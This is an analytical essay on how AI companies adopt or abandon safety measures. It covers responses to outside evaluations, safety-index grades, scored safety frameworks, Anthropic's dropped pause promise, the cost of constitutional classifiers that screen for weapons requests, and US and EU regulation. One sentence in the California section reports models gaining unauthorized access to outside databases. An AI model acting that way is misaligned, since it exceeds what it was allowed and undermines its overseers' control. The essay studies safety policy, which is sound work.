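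In the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined what companies do when outsiders find something wrong. They collected 449 reports, containing 1,120 separate findings, that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the findings as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under the developers' own policies. They then looked for responses to 179 findings that met preset criteria for a significant risk.

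A response counted only if it was a specific step in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and credit the finding. Casper and colleagues found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 warnings that have no documented response. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without naming the people who found the problem. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of a fix can help attackers. The 25 documented responses are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate, and public documents can't show how much higher the true number is.

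The study also has no comparison group. To test the theory of preventive innovations, we would need to know how often companies publicly respond when outsiders find a performance flaw, such as poor arithmetic, in their models. If companies credit outsiders just as rarely for those findings, the 86 percent reflects how they handle publicity in general, not their attitude to prevention.

Still, a safeguard spreads poorly when a developer doesn't document it, because other developers with the same flaw learn nothing from the fix. The people who found the problem also can't easily check whether the fix worked. In Rogers's terms, the fix lacks observability, and the adopter is partly responsible for that.

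Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented use in policy, but only one case involved binding government action. They suggest that AI needs formal rules, modeled on those for food, drugs and transportation, on how companies respond to outside findings and who checks the result.

### Grades for present and future harms

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine developers in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Two of the areas allow a comparison between harms that AI already causes and catastrophes it might cause. "Current harms" mainly covers models' scores on safety tests and how well their safeguards hold, along with recorded incidents and the company's response to them. "Existential safety" covers plans, monitoring and research for controlling future systems that match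 or exceed human abilities.

| Developer | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The nine developers average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety on the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. Seven scored higher on current harms, and none scored lower. The theory of preventive innovations would predict roughly this pattern. A company can face lawsuits and bad press now if its chatbot hurts users, but it loses nothing this year by lacking a plan for controlling superhuman systems.

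But a gap between grades in two areas can also arise because one has a harder standard to meet. A developer can score well on today's safety tests with existing methods, while nobody may yet know how to write a credible plan for controlling systems that don't exist. A D+ could therefore reflect either neglect or the difficulty of the task.

The institute acknowledges several other weaknesses. Its reviewers relied mainly on public information and on survey answers from five of the nine companies, so they could not always distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Each reviewer also decided how to weigh the evidence. Because the institute publishes only average grades, readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

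The index also reflects the institute's own views. One of the ten indicators in another area is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The grades are reasonable evidence that a panel of specialists found every company's preparations for a catastrophe poor. They would be better evidence about whether prevention spreads more slowly than performance improvements if the reviewers had also graded something with an immediate payoff, such as how well each company tests its models' coding ability.

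### Twelve safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's own policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies voluntarily pledged to write frameworks, and by December 2025 twelve had one.

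By this measure, a purely preventive innovation spread about as fast as RLHF did after its first success in 2022, among a similarly small group of companies. But a company can adopt a framework by publishing a document that may commit it to very little.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

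| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The last column is useful because it doesn't depend on comparing a young industry with nuclear power. A typical company could triple its score by copying commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

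The gap is widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Most of the companies scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Technical difficulty and lost performance can't explain the gap, because a company can appoint a risk officer without a research breakthrough and without making its models less capable. Managers may not want to give someone else the power to stop a release.

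All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise worded this way.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. A company could do much more or much less than its framework requires. They also point out that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

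### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause development and release if it could not introduce those safeguards in time. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment.

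One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By then its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

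The company also cited politics. It had hoped governments would see the danger as models improved and help coordinate safeguards, but the American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Its other main reason was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described protecting models from theft by the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible."

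An executive also cited competition, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Reducing risk alone can seem pointless to an AI company. Suppose six developers each run a 1 percent risk per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 5.9 percent. If one of them halves its own risk, the total falls only to 5.4 percent. If all six do so, it falls to 3 percent. The company that acts alone pays the full cost of its safeguards, but everyone, including its own staff, is only slightly safer. Anthropic also argues that a company that paused alone could leave less careful rivals in the lead.

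Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, came to see the change more favorably. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that the company would really pause. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would have been very expensive. The new version kept all the existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk.

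But Williams and Freund also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The old promise at least made it embarrassing to release a model without the required safeguards. A risk report that describes a serious danger will attract less attention than a broken promise, and the company could still release the model.

They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The Future of Life Institute reports that by the summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's decision can't explain all such retreats, since Stelling and colleagues had already found some weakened commitments in December 2025.

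These companies were giving up a protection they had once adopted, as homeowners do when they let flood insurance lapse, but for a different reason. Homeowners pay for insurance every year, so a run of dry years makes it look wasteful. A promise to pause places almost no burden on a company until a model comes close to the threshold. The promise was easy to make in 2023, but keeping it would have become difficult at about the time the protection was needed.

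### The argument from the alignment tax

Competition may also discourage developers from using safeguards more generally. Customers may notice a safeguard's alignment tax (any loss of performance or added expense), but they can't see that the company has become less likely to cause a catastrophe. A rival that leaves out the safeguard can therefore offer a better or cheaper product, win more customers and spend more on its next model. After a few rounds, the leading companies will tend to be those with the lowest alignment tax.

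If the argument is right, warnings about catastrophe will do little good, and researchers should concentrate on making safeguards cheap, as Gleave recommends. The argument assumes that a company itself gains little by preventing a catastrophe and that safeguards stay expensive.

The companies' behavior doesn't fit the argument perfectly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the company had recently put off training its next model for six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. That is a sacrifice in a fast-moving field, and the company made it months after dropping its promise to pause. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic was already one of the leaders.

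### The cost of screening for weapons requests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers allow a more precise test because the company has published figures on their drawbacks. These AI systems check a chatbot's conversations and block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them using a set of written rules, called a constitution.

Ordinary customers see no benefit from the classifiers, which make answers slightly more expensive and occasionally refuse harmless questions. Anyone the classifiers protect from an attack will probably never know it. If a high alignment tax keeps companies from adopting safeguards, the effect should be easiest to see in a case like this.

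| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The figures for the first version come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The 0.38 percent is the rise in refusals of harmless requests. It wasn't statistically significant because it was only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Over a million conversations, that rise would mean 3,800 extra refusals, compared with 500 refusals at the later version's rate. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the later version's computing cost and reports that that version is more robust than the first.

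*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing power its classifiers needed. The original version checked questions and answers separately. Anthropic first replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question, which increased the computing power needed by about 50 percent.

They then split the work into two stages. A small model screened every conversation and passed about one in ten to a model roughly three times as expensive to run. If running the larger model on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost

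1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so it was the obvious place to save more. The final design replaces the small model with a "linear probe," a simple calculation on signals the chatbot already produces while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computing.

With these and other improvements, the final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads questions and answers together. That fits the company's figure of about 1 percent, since 23.7 × 1.5 / 40 is about 0.9.

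In May 2025, Anthropic turned on a set of safeguards that included classifiers, despite the first version's high overhead. Cunningham and colleagues published a more efficient design in January 2026. They write that the first version's overhead had limited how practical it was to deploy, while Anthropic says that its safeguards came "at reasonable costs." Both statements can be true if the classifiers in service had less overhead than the ones in the original study, or if the company used them only on some models.

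Anthropic partly credits its framework, which made the safeguards a condition of releasing a sufficiently capable model. This suggests that an internal rule can get a company to accept a high tax, at least for a while. Accepting the tax also gave the company a strong reason to reduce it, and the assumption that the tax stays high was wrong in this case.

Engineers can't reduce the burden of every safeguard in this way. They can find a cheaper method of screening conversations, but they can't shorten a 90-day wait that a company has promised.

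Suppose a company that cares only about its owners is worth $500 billion and spends $10 billion a year running its models. If it believes that classifiers would cut its yearly chance of a ruinous accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, they are worth $2.5 billion a year to the owners. The first version would cost $2.37 billion a year, so the company would barely come out ahead. The later version would cost $100 million a year, for a net gain of $2.4 billion.

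These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on a risk that nobody can measure. If the chance of a ruinous accident were a tenth as large, the classifiers would be worth $250 million a year to the owners. The first version would then be a bad investment, but the later one would still pay for itself. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else, which would be most of the harm in a serious attack.

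If the tax was the main obstacle, more of Anthropic's rivals should have adopted similar classifiers once the design that lowered it was public. Their behavior would be the best evidence, because Anthropic's own researchers developed the method and so it isn't a typical adopter. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, but it doesn't name them or give dates.

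### California and the European Union

California and the European Union now require some developers to have safety frameworks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework covering the models they use internally as well as those they release. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

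The fine is small compared with the cost of many safeguards. The company in the example above would save $100 million a year by leaving out even the cheaper classifiers. By contrast, the penalty under the railroads' Safety Appliance Act was more than the cost of equipping a car. But a regulator could fine an AI company more than once, and the company might mind the publicity more than the fine.

The law could also encourage companies to make vague promises, because these are harder to violate. Companies can also change their promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

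The European Union's AI Act gives developers less discretion over general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks." Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria.

Legal pressure seems to have improved companies' written safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Mistral, the leading European developer, had published no framework.

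*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents California's SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California trusts companies to design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose information, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

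The railroad commission's accident statistics helped persuade Congress to act in 1893, and reports of AI incidents might do the same. Such reports can't show directly whether a safeguard prevents catastrophes, as the figure of 4,700 company-years illustrates. But smaller incidents are already happening. Singer and colleagues mention models that found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They think California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to build up the organizations that can check companies' claims.

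### Asking for a federal law

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a plan for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan starts from the view that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, developers would have to assess their risks, submit to independent audits and have evaluators working inside the company. They would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release.

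Such a rule would reduce the competitive part of the alignment tax. A company that waits 90 days loses much less ground if its competitors have to wait too. Its sales would still be delayed, and the public would wait longer for any benefits of the next model.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. The requirements would impose fixed costs that large developers could absorb more easily, and Sacks thought they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

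Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Lawmakers can avoid much of this burden by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does from its framework requirement. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks might cover those models too.

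Dave Karpf made almost the opposite objection to an earlier essay by Amodei, from September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially guided by a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared METR, an independent evaluation group that would monitor Anthropic, to a bank supervisor. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

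The November plan partly answers this objection, since Amodei now writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." How fully it does so would depend on the penalties. A power to block a release would probably worry a developer much more than a $1 million fine.

Railroad companies mostly opposed the law that made their trains safer, whereas some leading AI companies are asking for a safety law. They may want one because it would let them be careful without falling behind, or because it would hold back newcomers. Both motives lead to the same public statements, so a better test is whether the companies support rules that would burden them more than their rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that the public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match those companies' commercial behavior or their positions on legislation.

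By early December, the calls for a federal law had led only to a voluntary agreement, which leading developers signed at the White House in September. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for a law to improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House may resist.

An American law would also not cover most of the work of Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.
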